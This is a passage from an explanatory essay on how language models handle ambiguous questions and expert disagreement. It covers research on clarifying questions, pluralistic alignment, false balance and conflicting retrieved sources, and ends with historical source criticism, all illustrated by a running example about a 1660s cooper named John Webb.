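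The strict test also depends on what counts as a "valid" answer. If two historians give different main reasons for Webb's departure and a grader accepts both as valid, the question counts as ambiguous even though the historians understand it the same way. The test separates ambiguity from disagreement only when someone can tell which answers are true.

### AmbigQA and its successors

For AmbigQA, Min and colleagues took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Earlier researchers had assumed that each had one answer. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer, then rewrote the question so that each version had only one. In the parts of the dataset reserved for development and testing, more than half of the questions had several answers. A sample of 100 shows why (some questions fit more than one type):

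| Source of ambiguity | Share | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 39% | In which season do Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*? | 5 (informally) or 7 (legally) |
| Property | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25, or 26 with a special episode |
| Person or thing | 23% | How many sacks does the American footballer Clay Matthews have? | 69.5 (Clay Matthews Jr.) or 91.5 (Clay Matthews III) |
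| Type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | Hillsong Live (the group) or Brooke Ligertwood (the lead singer) |
| Time | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | Depends on the season |
| Several questions in one | 3% | Who was British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill and Victor Hope |

The two Webbs belong to the third type, so a system that looked only for shared names would miss most ambiguity. People also miss readings. Min and colleagues compared the answers that two workers found for the same questions, and the overlap was 60.8 on a scale where 100 means identical lists.

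An ideal AmbigQA system gives every answer, each with its own rewritten question. Min and colleagues chose this format because a clarifying question would prolong the user's search. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead supplied a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions. A language model drafted the clarifying questions, and people revised them where necessary.

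Lee and colleagues relabeled 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous, because each has only one reading under their test. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its answers give the same place by peak, state and country. Lee and colleagues' own dataset has 4,703 queries, including about 1,500 that are broken or unfinished, such as "where is the".

### Choose, answer both or ask

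A model that detects two readings can choose one and say so ("Assuming you mean the cooper, 1664"), answer both, or ask which one the user means. Suppose 60% of people who ask about John Webb mean the cooper and 40% mean the schoolmaster. Suppose also that a user takes 10 seconds to answer a clarifying question, 30 seconds to notice and correct a wrong reading, and 3 seconds to read a second date.

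Choosing the cooper costs nothing when that is right and 30 seconds when it is wrong, so the average cost is 0.4 × 30 = 12 seconds. Asking costs everyone 10 seconds and answering both costs everyone 3. The model should therefore give both dates. But the best response changes with the request:

| Request | Choose and say so | Answer both | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date, readings at 60% and 40% | 12 s | **3 s** | 10 s |
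| A page on Webb's life (20 s to skim the extra page), 60% and 40% | 12 s | 20 s | **10 s** |
| A page on Webb's life, 90% and 10% | **3 s** | 20 s | 10 s |

Asking the user is better than choosing a reading when asking takes less time than the chance of a wrong choice multiplied by the time needed to correct it. If the model would choose a reading that is 60% likely over one that is 40% likely, and a mistake takes 30 seconds to correct, that limit is 12 seconds. If the model is about to order a paid copy of Webb's will, a mistake would be a far greater loss than 30 seconds, so it should ask.

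When a model chooses one reading of a question, it can save the user a lot of time by saying which one. If it answers only "1664", a descendant of the schoolmaster may put the wrong date in a family tree. If that mistake took ten minutes to find and undo, the average time lost when the model chooses a reading would rise from 12 seconds to 240.

The table also depends on the user being able to answer the question. Someone who has only found the name in an old letter may not know that there were two Webbs, let alone which one the letter mentions. A useful question therefore includes the trades and dates that distinguish them, which is almost the same as answering for both when the answers are this short.

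A model that always chooses the more likely reading always inconveniences the same 40% of users, which an average across all users doesn't show. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies a similar problem with a mathematical model of users' preferences. Preferences are often correlated, so a system can infer some of them from others and ask the user fewer questions. But inference has systematic biases, and asking reduces them but makes more work for the user.

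"I don't know" is a poor response in all three rows of the table. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* reserves it for questions nobody can answer, such as what the weather will be in 2050, because in other cases the model could try to resolve the uncertainty.

### How systems detect ambiguity

One way to detect an ambiguous question is to ask the model whether it is ambiguous, though *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) describes models' ability to judge this as underdeveloped. Another way is to sample several answers and see how much they vary. The system in *Empowering Language Models with Active Inquiry for Deeper Understanding* (2024) asks the user for clarification when the variation is high.

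Sampled answers can vary for two reasons, though. Suppose six of ten samples give 1664 and four give 1681. The model may have learned about both men and switch between them, or it may have learned a single date poorly. Semantic entropy is 0.67 nats in both cases. The user can help only in the first case, by saying which man they mean, because someone asking when the cooper left can't supply the date.

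Specifying one reading at a time and sampling again can separate the causes. If all ten answers about "John Webb the cooper" give 1664, and all ten about the schoolmaster give 1681, the variation came from the two readings. If the years still vary, the model lacks reliable information about them. The test fails when the training data covers only one Webb, because the model then answers 1664 every time and appears certain, although the question is ambiguous.

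Lee and colleagues built a detector that looks for contradictions between answers. It is called ARCHIVE, but it has nothing to do with historical archives. It works in four steps:

1. A small classifier picks out broken or unfinished queries.
2. For the rest, a language model writes up to ten distinct answers that cover different readings.
3. Another model compares every pair and estimates whether one answer implies, contradicts or is neutral towards the other.
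4. A final classifier uses these comparisons and the question itself to decide whether the question is ambiguous.

An invented answer that contradicts all the others could make the classifier wrongly label a question ambiguous. Lee and colleagues therefore inserted one false answer into training examples and trained the classifier to give the same result as it would without that answer. This should help with a single false answer, but if a model guesses five different years, its answers all contradict one another, and the classifier may still mistake this for ambiguity.

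On short factual questions without supporting documents, and with Qwen2.5-14B writing the answers, the ARCHIVE detector had an F1 score of 61 for ambiguous questions and 86 for unambiguous ones, where 100 is perfect. The score for ambiguous questions combines the share of them that the detector caught with the share of the questions it labeled ambiguous that really were. The score for unambiguous questions is calculated the same way. A detector based on the entropy of the answers scored 50 and 2, because it labeled almost every question ambiguous.

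On the full dataset, with documents where available, ARCHIVE scored about 90 on both. Much of that came from easy cases like broken queries, where it scored almost 100. It scored only 66 on well-formed questions with several readings, such as the one about Webb. Qwen2.5-14B scored 59 on those when given the definitions and asked to reason. Newer models may do better, but these questions are still the difficult part of the problem.

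### Asking something useful

A clarifying question can be fluent and polite but still useless if the answer doesn't narrow down what the user means. "Are you interested in the seventeenth century?" would not distinguish between two men who both left in that century, whereas asking for Webb's trade would remove all 0.67 nats of uncertainty about who he was. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, trains agents by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. The agents completed more tasks and needed very few extra exchanges.

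Zhao, Fang and Cheng (ACL 2026) test when a model asks the user a question and what it asks. Their benchmark, AskBench, turns ordinary questions with known answers into conversations. One part of the benchmark leaves out something the model needs to know about the user's intention, and another introduces a false premise. A second model answers the first model's questions as the user, then judges its final answer. Explicit checkpoints prevent a model from earning full credit for asking just any question. However, the simulated user is probably more cooperative than a real one, and can always supply the missing detail.

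### Training a model to give several answers

A model needs to have more than one answer in mind before it can list them or ask about them. Ordinary reinforcement learning works against this by rewarding the single most probable answer. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extend RLCR, which rewards accurate confidence in one answer, to a set of *K* different answers. The model reasons once, writes all *K*, and gives each a confidence *q*. Its reward is:

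reward = number of correct answers − (1/K) × Σ (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for an answer in the key and 0 for any other. Suppose the model assigns 60% to 1664 and 40% to 1681. If the key contains only 1664, the reward is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.84. If the key contains both years, the reward is 2 − (0.16 + 0.36) ÷ 2 = 1.74.

In the second case, the model could have earned the full 2 points by stating 100% for both dates. A model trained with an answer key that accepts every reading therefore learns that both dates are right, but not which man the user probably meant. To learn to state 60% and 40%, it needs examples whose keys record the intended reading.

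Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers per problem on three kinds of task. The first was to suggest diagnoses from a short description of a patient, where several could count as correct. The second was to answer HotpotQA questions with needed paragraphs missing, as in the original RLCR experiments. The third was to solve small programming problems, each with many possible solutions. The table compares this model with one trained by ordinary RLCR and sampled three times.

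| Task | Training | Correct answers per set of three | First answer right | Calibration error of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis | Several answers | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Several answers | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |
| Programming | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 0.53 |
| Programming | Several answers | 1.38 | 48% | 0.37 |

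The new training produced more correct answers on every task, and the model wrote far less text because it didn't repeat its reasoning. Three diagnoses took 510 tokens, instead of the 1,378 that repeated sampling used. Prompting alone was not enough, since the model trained on single answers averaged only 0.49 correct when Puri and colleagues asked it for three diagnoses at once.

But the first diagnosis was right less often (43% compared with 55%), so a user who reads only the first line would be worse off. On HotpotQA, the model's confidences also tended to add up to 100%, as if one of its answers had to be correct, even though fewer than 30% of its sets of answers contained the right one. If it did the same with Webb's motive, it would divide all the probability among debt, religion and a quarrel, and leave none for a motive no one has thought of.

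None of these tasks involves a question with two readings. Puri and colleagues call the HotpotQA questions ambiguous, but those questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. The method would suit ambiguous questions if it also said which reading each answer belongs to. Without that, "1664 (60%), 1681 (40%)" looks like doubt about one man's date, even when the years belong to two different men. AmbigQA's rewritten questions would solve this by attaching "the cooper" to one year and "the schoolmaster" to the other.

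### What clarifying questions do to users

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people each worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half received a recommendation straight away, and half first answered two clarifying questions.

In one scenario, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they would rather fit it themselves or pay someone, and its recommendation followed their choice. For each participant, one of the three recommendations met every stated requirement and two contained a planted mistake. For instance, the assistant might tell a participant who chose to fit the lock themselves to use a bracket that took two weeks to arrive. Anyone could find the mistake by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements.

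| Outcome | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Requested a change to suit a preference | 19% | 11% |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a recommendation with a mistake unchanged | 39% | 52% |

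The questions made people feel better understood and left them with fewer preferences to explain. But people also checked less, and their acceptance of bad recommendations rose about as much as their acceptance of good ones.

Most of the extra mistakes people accepted were in the parts the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake in those parts, compared with 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the decision feel settled, or that people read text less critically when it matches their own choice. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also tested missing preferences rather than ambiguous wording, and the participants wouldn't have to use the apartment or lock they accepted.

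Few of the study's participants seem to have been annoyed by the clarifying questions. Only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort, and participants rated the two questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness. A common complaint about clarifying questions is that they shift work to the user. *Interactive Large Language Models for Reliable Answering Under Incomplete Context* makes this complaint about earlier systems that asked too readily, and proposes asking only when the model's uncertainty is high.

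These questions were unusually good, though, because the researchers chose them from a larger set of candidates and each came with two ready-made answers. The researchers did not test ten mediocre questions or vary when the assistant asked. Asking constantly is a risk in practice. In an analysis of 300 unscripted sessions with AI agents, behaviour ranged from asking too much, in 52% of sessions, to never asking at all.

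When the assistant asked two good questions, the greater drawback was probably that people checked its recommendations less. Those who answered the questions spent about 26 seconds less reviewing each recommendation and 21 seconds less deciding what to do with it, so the exchange may have saved them time overall. In the Webb example, a user who has just chosen the cooper might accept "he left because of debt" too readily, although they only clarified which man they meant. Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants show what an exchange has settled and what remains open. Here the model could add, "The register confirms the year but doesn't include a reason."

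## Disagreement: when informed people give different answers

The user has chosen the cooper, but two historians disagree about why he left. Another clarifying question won't help, because the user has nothing to add. How the model should answer depends on what the historians disagree about and how much support each side has.

### Facts, interpretations and values

*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) reports how language models responded to 14 disputed statements. Three of the statements show different ways people can disagree about the past.

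Informed people disagree about whether the population, language and culture of Dacia, a Roman province in what is now Romania, continued there after the emperor Aurelian withdrew. This is a disagreement about a fact, so newly discovered graves or inscriptions could in principle settle it.

Another statement is that Michael the Brave, who brought Wallachia, Transylvania and Moldavia under his rule in 1600, had a national goal of uniting all Romanians. Two historians could agree about every campaign and letter and still interpret them differently, because they disagree about whether the word "national" fits a prince of 1600 or belongs to a later age.

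Whether the 1920 Treaty of Trianon was a historical injustice to the Hungarian population is a matter of values. People who agree on where the borders were drawn, the census figures and what happened in the negotiations can still disagree about it.

Real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement. The question of Michael's motive, for example, is partly factual. But the distinction still helps a model write an answer. For the Dacians, it should give the evidence and say what would settle the matter. For Michael, it should say what each reading explains well or badly. For Trianon, it should name the values in conflict without settling the question by counting historians, since knowing more about a treaty doesn't make someone an authority on justice.

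### A model can be certain that experts are divided

Suppose a user asks why so many craftsmen left Webb's town in the 1660s, and that in a survey of 100 historians, 70 say debt, 25 say religious persecution and 5 say fear of plague. A model that has read the survey can be 99% sure that historians are divided this way.

Its confidence in "debt" is a different matter. It could mean how often the model writes "debt", what share of historians favour debt, or how likely it is that debt was the main cause. These need not match. For example, the share could differ from the likelihood if most of the 70 copied the same book.

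A model that names one cause per answer, in the same proportions as the historians, has a semantic entropy of about 0.75 nats. A model that explains the whole dispute every time has a semantic entropy of 0, because all its answers mean the same thing. That zero reflects certainty about the state of the debate rather than about the cause. A spread of answers also doesn't show that a debate exists, even if a model's predicted dates happen to match one.

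### Three targets

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three targets that developers could aim for if confidence is the wrong quantity.

Overton pluralism means covering all the reasonable positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Distributional pluralism means giving each position as often as a chosen group of people does. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a standpoint that the user or developer names, such as a school of thought. The table applies all three to the craftsmen.

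| Target | What one user reads | What 100 users read |
|---|---|---|
| The most common view only | Debt | Debt, 100 times |
| Overton pluralism | Debt, persecution and plague, with the case for each | The same three positions, 100 times |
| Distributional pluralism | One cause | Debt about 70 times, persecution about 25, plague about 5 |
| Steerable pluralism, with "answer as a historian who stresses religion" | The case for persecution | The same case, whenever someone asks for that standpoint |

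Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it informs individual readers poorly. The model would tell about five users in 100 that the craftsmen fled the plague, without mentioning that few historians think so. Steerable pluralism suits a student who wants the best case for one side, provided that the answer names the side. Overton pluralism suits most readers, but its definition requires only that all three positions appear. An answer could therefore give each position an equal paragraph, although 14 times as many historians hold A as hold C. It would be better to include the frequencies: "Most historians surveyed blame debt, about a quarter blame persecution, and a few blame the plague."

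Someone also has to choose whose views count. Suppose economic historians favour debt over persecution by 80% to 20%, and an equal number of church historians favour persecution by the same margin. A model that swapped the two groups' views would still match the overall 50–50 split, but it would be wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses a similar calculation to show why matching an average is weak evidence that a model represents each group's views accurately. Only four papers in its survey tied Overton pluralism to a defined group of people, and none of the four analysed countries or subgroups separately.

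Ordinary post-training may already push models from giving different answers on different occasions towards covering several views in one answer. Earlier researchers had found that post-training makes a model's answers less varied. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes much of this to models dropping irrelevant material and combining what used to be several different answers into one longer answer. If that is right, a reader can see some of the lost variety within a single answer.

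### How much of the range models cover

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the first target into a score:

coverage = number of viewpoints the answer represents ÷ number of viewpoints people hold

An answer about the craftsmen would score 2/3 (0.67) whether it gave debt and persecution or debt and plague. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, so the answer with persecution would score 0.95 and the one with plague 0.75.

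To find out which viewpoints exist, the researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, on subjects from gun control to family life. They wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight models represented them. A program grouped people who voted alike. An answer counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's members rated it at least 4 on average.

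| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the best model | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| An imaginary answer covering only the largest group | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| All eight models' answers pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Seven of the eight models had a lower weighted score than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. On the gun-control question, participants fell into six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, scoring 0.33 (0.66 weighted), and the other seven models covered none.

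The scores probably make models look somewhat worse than they are. People who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, so it is hard for any answer to average 4 in a large group. The unweighted score also counts a viewpoint held by one person as much as the majority's. About 60 people answered each question, and on universal basic income three models got their whole score from covering a viewpoint with a weight of 1.7%, which is one person.

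Covering more views may not make a model look fair. In an earlier study of seven models and 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to be rated less politically neutral (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but the two measures clearly differ. For example, a bland centrist answer can seem neutral to everyone while representing very few people's views.

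Poole-Dayan and colleagues later scored three newer models on the political questions, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, so newer models were not consistently better. The predicted scores usually rank models much as people do, but they would have placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet second instead of seventh.

### Training a model to cover more

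In February 2026, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, introduced a way to train for coverage directly. The model lists perspectives on a situation and then summarizes them. A small program compares the list with a set of reference perspectives, and the reward is roughly:

reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + up to 0.2 for correct formatting

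Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the list matches. Each item can match only one reference, so a model can't get credit for three perspectives with one vague sentence. Uniqueness is the share of listed items that are distinct. Without the uniqueness term, a 3-billion-parameter model padded its answers to raise coverage, and they kept getting longer during training.

| Model | Match with reference perspectives: prompted | Match: trained | Overton benchmark: prompted | Overton benchmark: trained |
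|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | not trained | 0.44 | not trained |

"Prompted" means the researchers asked for several perspectives, a request the trained models no longer needed. Both small models beat GPT-5.4 on situations like those in the training data. On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, with a model as judge, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead of the trained Qwen3-8B. So the small models partly learned to match one dataset, though they also improved on new questions.

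The reference perspectives are the method's main weakness. A language model generated them and people only checked them afterwards, so Fu and colleagues warn that they may favour majority values. The reward also doesn't measure whether a perspective has any support. Suppose a model lists debt, persecution and a curse on the town. The list matches two of the three reference perspectives and repeats nothing, so with perfect formatting it scores about 1.5. It would score the same without the curse, and only 1.4 if a second version of debt replaced the curse. The training therefore discourages repeated perspectives but not invented ones. Wu and Bodhwani argue more generally that many different answers don't prove pluralism unless people hold them.

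### Twelve models and 25 physicians

A model that can describe several positions well may still have to choose between them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, May 2026) tested how models choose. The researchers wrote 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations that favour different values. In one, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which protects the patient from harm, or discharge them, which respects their autonomy. Twenty-five US physicians chose once in each case, and 12 models chose ten times in each.

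The physicians were often divided. Their typical split was about 18 to 7, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70% of the votes. By contrast, 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases. A model's consistency was almost no guide to whether physicians agreed. The correlation between model variation and physician disagreement averaged −0.005 and was at most 0.29 for any model.

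The consistency mostly held when the researchers rephrased the cases, which changed fewer than 9% of decisions. Asking again with the same wording changed 3%, and reversing the values at stake changed 23%. When the researchers stopped telling the models that they had to choose, the models still recommended one option about 99% of the time.

Their explanations were much more balanced, mentioning on average 86% of the values at stake, with both sides counted equally. This test is lenient, because mentioning patient autonomy is easier than presenting the view of a doctor who would put it first. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) reports a similar gap for book reviews. When prompted to adopt different personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that human reviewers raised, but all the models covered far fewer of the reviewers' perspectives on those topics.

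It would be unfair to blame the models for consistency alone. The researchers compared one model's repeated answers with 25 different people, and a single physician who saw the same case ten times might be just as consistent. The 12 models also differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. The trouble is scale. A patient can get a second opinion from another doctor, but everyone who asks the same model gets the same doctor. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, appeared to give patient autonomy a weight of 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. (These weights are rough, since they depend on how physicians labelled the values in each case.)

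A model could recommend one option and add that many doctors would choose the other, and which value would lead them to it. It doesn't have to recommend each option in proportion to the physicians' votes, which would leave a patient's treatment to chance. To describe the disagreement, it needs information about the doctors' views, which the consistency of its own answers doesn't provide.

### Romanian history in four languages

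A model can also answer consistently within one language but differently in another. Cocu and colleagues gave their 14 statements to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian. They asked for a yes or no, then a rating from 1 to 10, then an essay of up to 500 words, which another model rated for stance.

Models often took different sides in different languages. Their answers were nearly the same in all four languages on well-documented matters, such as whether the Antonescu regime was responsible for its crimes in the Holocaust. On whether Romanians were a majority in Transylvania in 1918, answers in Hungarian scored only 0.38 for agreement with the overall consensus, where 1 is complete agreement. Answers in Russian scored 0.31 on the Dacians and 0.15 on whether Ceaușescu's early contributions to the people's welfare were beyond dispute.

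The format also affected the answers. Some models answered "yes" to a statement but then gave it a low rating. Even in the same language and format, a model gave the same yes or no in all four runs only 75% to 81% of the time, depending on the language.

Part of this instability comes from the test. The prompt required a one-word answer and ruled out "It depends", which is close to the right answer for Michael the Brave. A model that rates the arguments as evenly balanced may well answer "yes" once and "no" the next time. The study also used a mix of models from 2025, several of them small. It didn't compare their answers with a survey of historians, so it can't show which language's answers were closest to expert opinion.

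But the differences between languages are harder to excuse. Cocu and colleagues attribute them to national narratives in the models' training texts. If so, asking a question in Hungarian is like asking for an answer from a Hungarian standpoint, except that the user didn't request that standpoint and isn't told about it. This hides a disagreement about values when the question is about Trianon. It is worse when the question is about the population of Transylvania, because the number of Romanians who lived there is the same whatever language the user asks in.

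Users can also accidentally steer a model by revealing what they think. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's free-form answers into separate claims and checks how many a model covers. Models covered fewer claims when the user's own belief was known, so those users heard less of the other side.

### The false-balance argument

All this seems to favour models that present more positions. The main objection is that they will create false balance, by making a weak position look as credible as a strong one. Its premises are:

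1. Readers assume that positions presented side by side have similar support.
2. On many questions, one position has much better support than the others.
3. A model that aims for coverage will present weak positions beside strong ones, unless it excludes the weak ones or shows how weak they are.
4. Models can't reliably do either.

Therefore, models that aim for coverage will mislead readers on many questions.

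The first premise is plausible for a bare list, but a writer can give debt four sentences and the plague one, and can say that few historians accept the plague explanation. The second is clearly true of climate change or evolution. It applies less well to Trianon, because no evidence could make one side's values better supported than the other's.

The third premise leaves open who decides which positions are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. These tests can conflict. A popular myth about the Dacians would pass only the second, while an archaeologist's new theory might pass only the first. People who know the evidence should use it to judge which factual claims and interpretations are reasonable. Popular support is a better reason to include a view about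 values, because the people who hold it have a stake in the answer.

Someone must still set a threshold. A rule that excluded positions held by fewer than 10% of historians would leave out the plague. That would be sensible if the five were repeating an old guess, but a serious mistake if only they had read a newly opened archive. A panel of experts could tell the difference, but it couldn't review every question people ask a chatbot.

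One reply is that a model can't avoid choosing which views to include, because giving only the most common view excludes all the others. Models also set limits that nobody has openly defended. *POW* (2025) tested which political positions models would argue for. Most couldn't or wouldn't argue for authoritarian positions or for economically right-wing, socially liberal ones, but would argue for positions further to the liberal left than their default. Users could judge these limits better if developers published them.

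Some evidence also suggests that models resist false balance where a consensus exists. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether a sceptical user could push three open models into treating established science and its fringe critics as equals. The models did not do this on climate change, vaccines or evolution. These are easy cases because the consensus on each is well known, so the result is weak evidence of how models would handle a dispute among a small group of specialists.

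Sorensen and colleagues propose that a model state the support for each position, but concede that the models of 2024 struggled to do so. When a survey exists, a model can report the figures and who was surveyed. When none exists, which is usual in history, "70% of historians" would be invented precision, and a model should go no further than "most of the historians who have written on this." Either way, it should give each side's reasons, because a headcount doesn't show whether the historians examined the records or copied one another. If the surviving evidence can't settle the question, the model should state that before reporting how many people hold each view.

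The argument is therefore a valid objection to unweighted lists and to rewards such as Fu and colleagues', which give the same credit for a position held by 5% as for one held by 70%. It doesn't show that models should hide minority positions.

### When retrieved sources conflict

A model that searches for documents before answering doesn't have to remember who holds which view, but it does have to decide what to do when the documents disagree. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, argue that this depends on why they disagree. Annotators examined the search results for 458 questions, about nine results for each, and sorted them into five types:

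| Relation between the sources | Example | Appropriate answer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | A plain answer, without doubts |
| Complementary answers | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine them, without staging a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Report the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries recognize same-sex marriage? | The latest figure |
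| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | The right date, ignoring the wrong source |

Reporting "both sides" is right in only one of the five rows. In the last one it would be false balance.

With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded appropriately to conflicting opinions only 36% of the time. It tended to give one view, or to give several while strongly favouring one. The figure rose to 73% when the model first had to name the type of conflict, and to 88% when Cattan and colleagues told it the correct type. So the model could describe a debate properly, but it often failed to identify one. Having to name the type slightly reduced appropriate answers on questions without any conflict, from 78% to 75%, and the errors there were often needless hedging. Identifying the type is still the difficult part, since the best model they tested got it right only 65%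 of the time, though later models may do better.

A search can also return a one-sided set of documents for a two-sided question. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) describes a system that balances the documents, then warns the model that they may still be one-sided and tells it to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. On a topic like evolution, that instruction could create false balance. The system limits this risk by telling the model to report disagreement only if the question is genuinely contested, but this again depends on the model correctly identifying such questions.

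A claim's source affects how models weigh it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when documents conflicted, 13 models ranked types of source by credibility in a highly consistent way. But repeating a claim from a source with low credibility could reverse a model's preference. This is the same problem as the forty books that copied one misread date, but with the copies in the search results instead of the training data.

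It helps to keep the sources separate in the answer. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) checks a claim against PubMed, Wikipedia and Google and reports the model's confidence for each, so a reader can see when one supports the claim and another doesn't. For the craftsmen, a model could do the same with books. It could report that two of the three books it found blame debt, but that the later of those two cites only the earlier, and that the third blames persecution, based on court records that neither of the others used.

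## What historical sources can and cannot support

To choose between books that blame debt and books that blame persecution, historians go back to the documents those books rely on. They ask who wrote each document, when, for whom, and with what access to the events, a method called source criticism. *Introduction to the Study of History* (Langlois and Seignobos, 1904) is the classic account of this method. In it, the historian first finds the documents, then establishes the correct text and identifies the author, and finally interprets the words and tests the author's good faith and accuracy.

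### What the town clerk could know

Suppose the clerk made each entry in the register within a few weeks of the event, for officials who needed to know who still owed the town tax. He could see that the cooper's shop was empty, but he had no access to Webb's accounts or beliefs. His entry is therefore good evidence of the year Webb left, but poor evidence of why. He also had no need to record a motive, so its absence doesn't suggest that Webb left for no particular reason.

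Now suppose a letter of 1690 is found in which a rival cooper wrote that Webb had fled his creditors. The debt would then be attested, because a source states it, but it could still be false. The rival wrote 26 years after the event, had gained customers when Webb left, and may have been repeating gossip. A careful answer would be "A rival wrote in 1690 that Webb had fled his creditors", which tells the reader who made the claim and when. A model that receives only the sentence about the creditors, without the rest of the letter, can't attribute the claim in this way.

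### How evidence is lost

Evidence of Webb's motive could have disappeared at several stages, and each loss has a different remedy.

| Loss | What might have happened | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Never recorded | Webb told his wife why they were leaving, and neither wrote it down | Nothing direct |
| Not kept | Webb wrote to his brother, who burned the letter | A copy, or another letter that mentions it |
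| Not catalogued | The letter lies in an unlisted box of another family's papers | An archivist who opens the box |
| Not digitised | The catalogue lists the letter, but nobody has put its text online | A scan and a transcription |

The losses add up quickly. If 1,000 people left towns like Webb's, somebody might have written down a reason for 200 of them. Archives might have kept 50 of those records, catalogued 30 and digitised 6. Even a training set containing everything online would then include reasons for only 6 of the 1,000 people, and those 6 would probably be a poor sample. If religious groups kept careful minutes while debtors burned their letters, five of the six might concern religion even though most of the 1,000 left because of debt.

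In the *Conclusion* to their manual, Langlois and Seignobos attribute much of the gap in the historical record to chance. Historians have a limited stock of documents, which can only shrink over time. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the Haitian anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot gives power a larger role. He identifies four moments at which silences enter history: when people make sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to write narratives, and when they decide in retrospect what was significant. Failing to record an event belongs to the first moment, and failing to keep or catalogue a document belongs to the second. Digitisation now affects the third, because historians and models most easily retrieve what is online. The fourth can leave a gap even where the records are excellent, as when people writing a town's history include its mayors but not its coopers.

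Trouillot separates these moments because the same remedy doesn't work for all of them. One of his chapters tells the story of a former slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution, which Trouillot could do by rearranging existing evidence. Another asks why Western historians gave the revolution itself so little attention. He offers no new facts there, because he thinks contemporaries found a successful slave revolution unthinkable and wrote their sources accordingly. Better searching could help a model recover the colonel's story, but it would do much less to correct the neglect of the revolution, since a model that read every one of those sources would also absorb their writers' judgement of what mattered.

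### The argument from silence

No surviving court paper mentions Webb. Historians often treat a gap like this as evidence that something didn't happen, an inference known as the argument from silence. Here it would run:

1. If a creditor had sued Webb, the court's clerk would have recorded it.
2. The record would have survived.
3. We would have found it.
4. We have found no such record.

Therefore, probably no creditor sued Webb.

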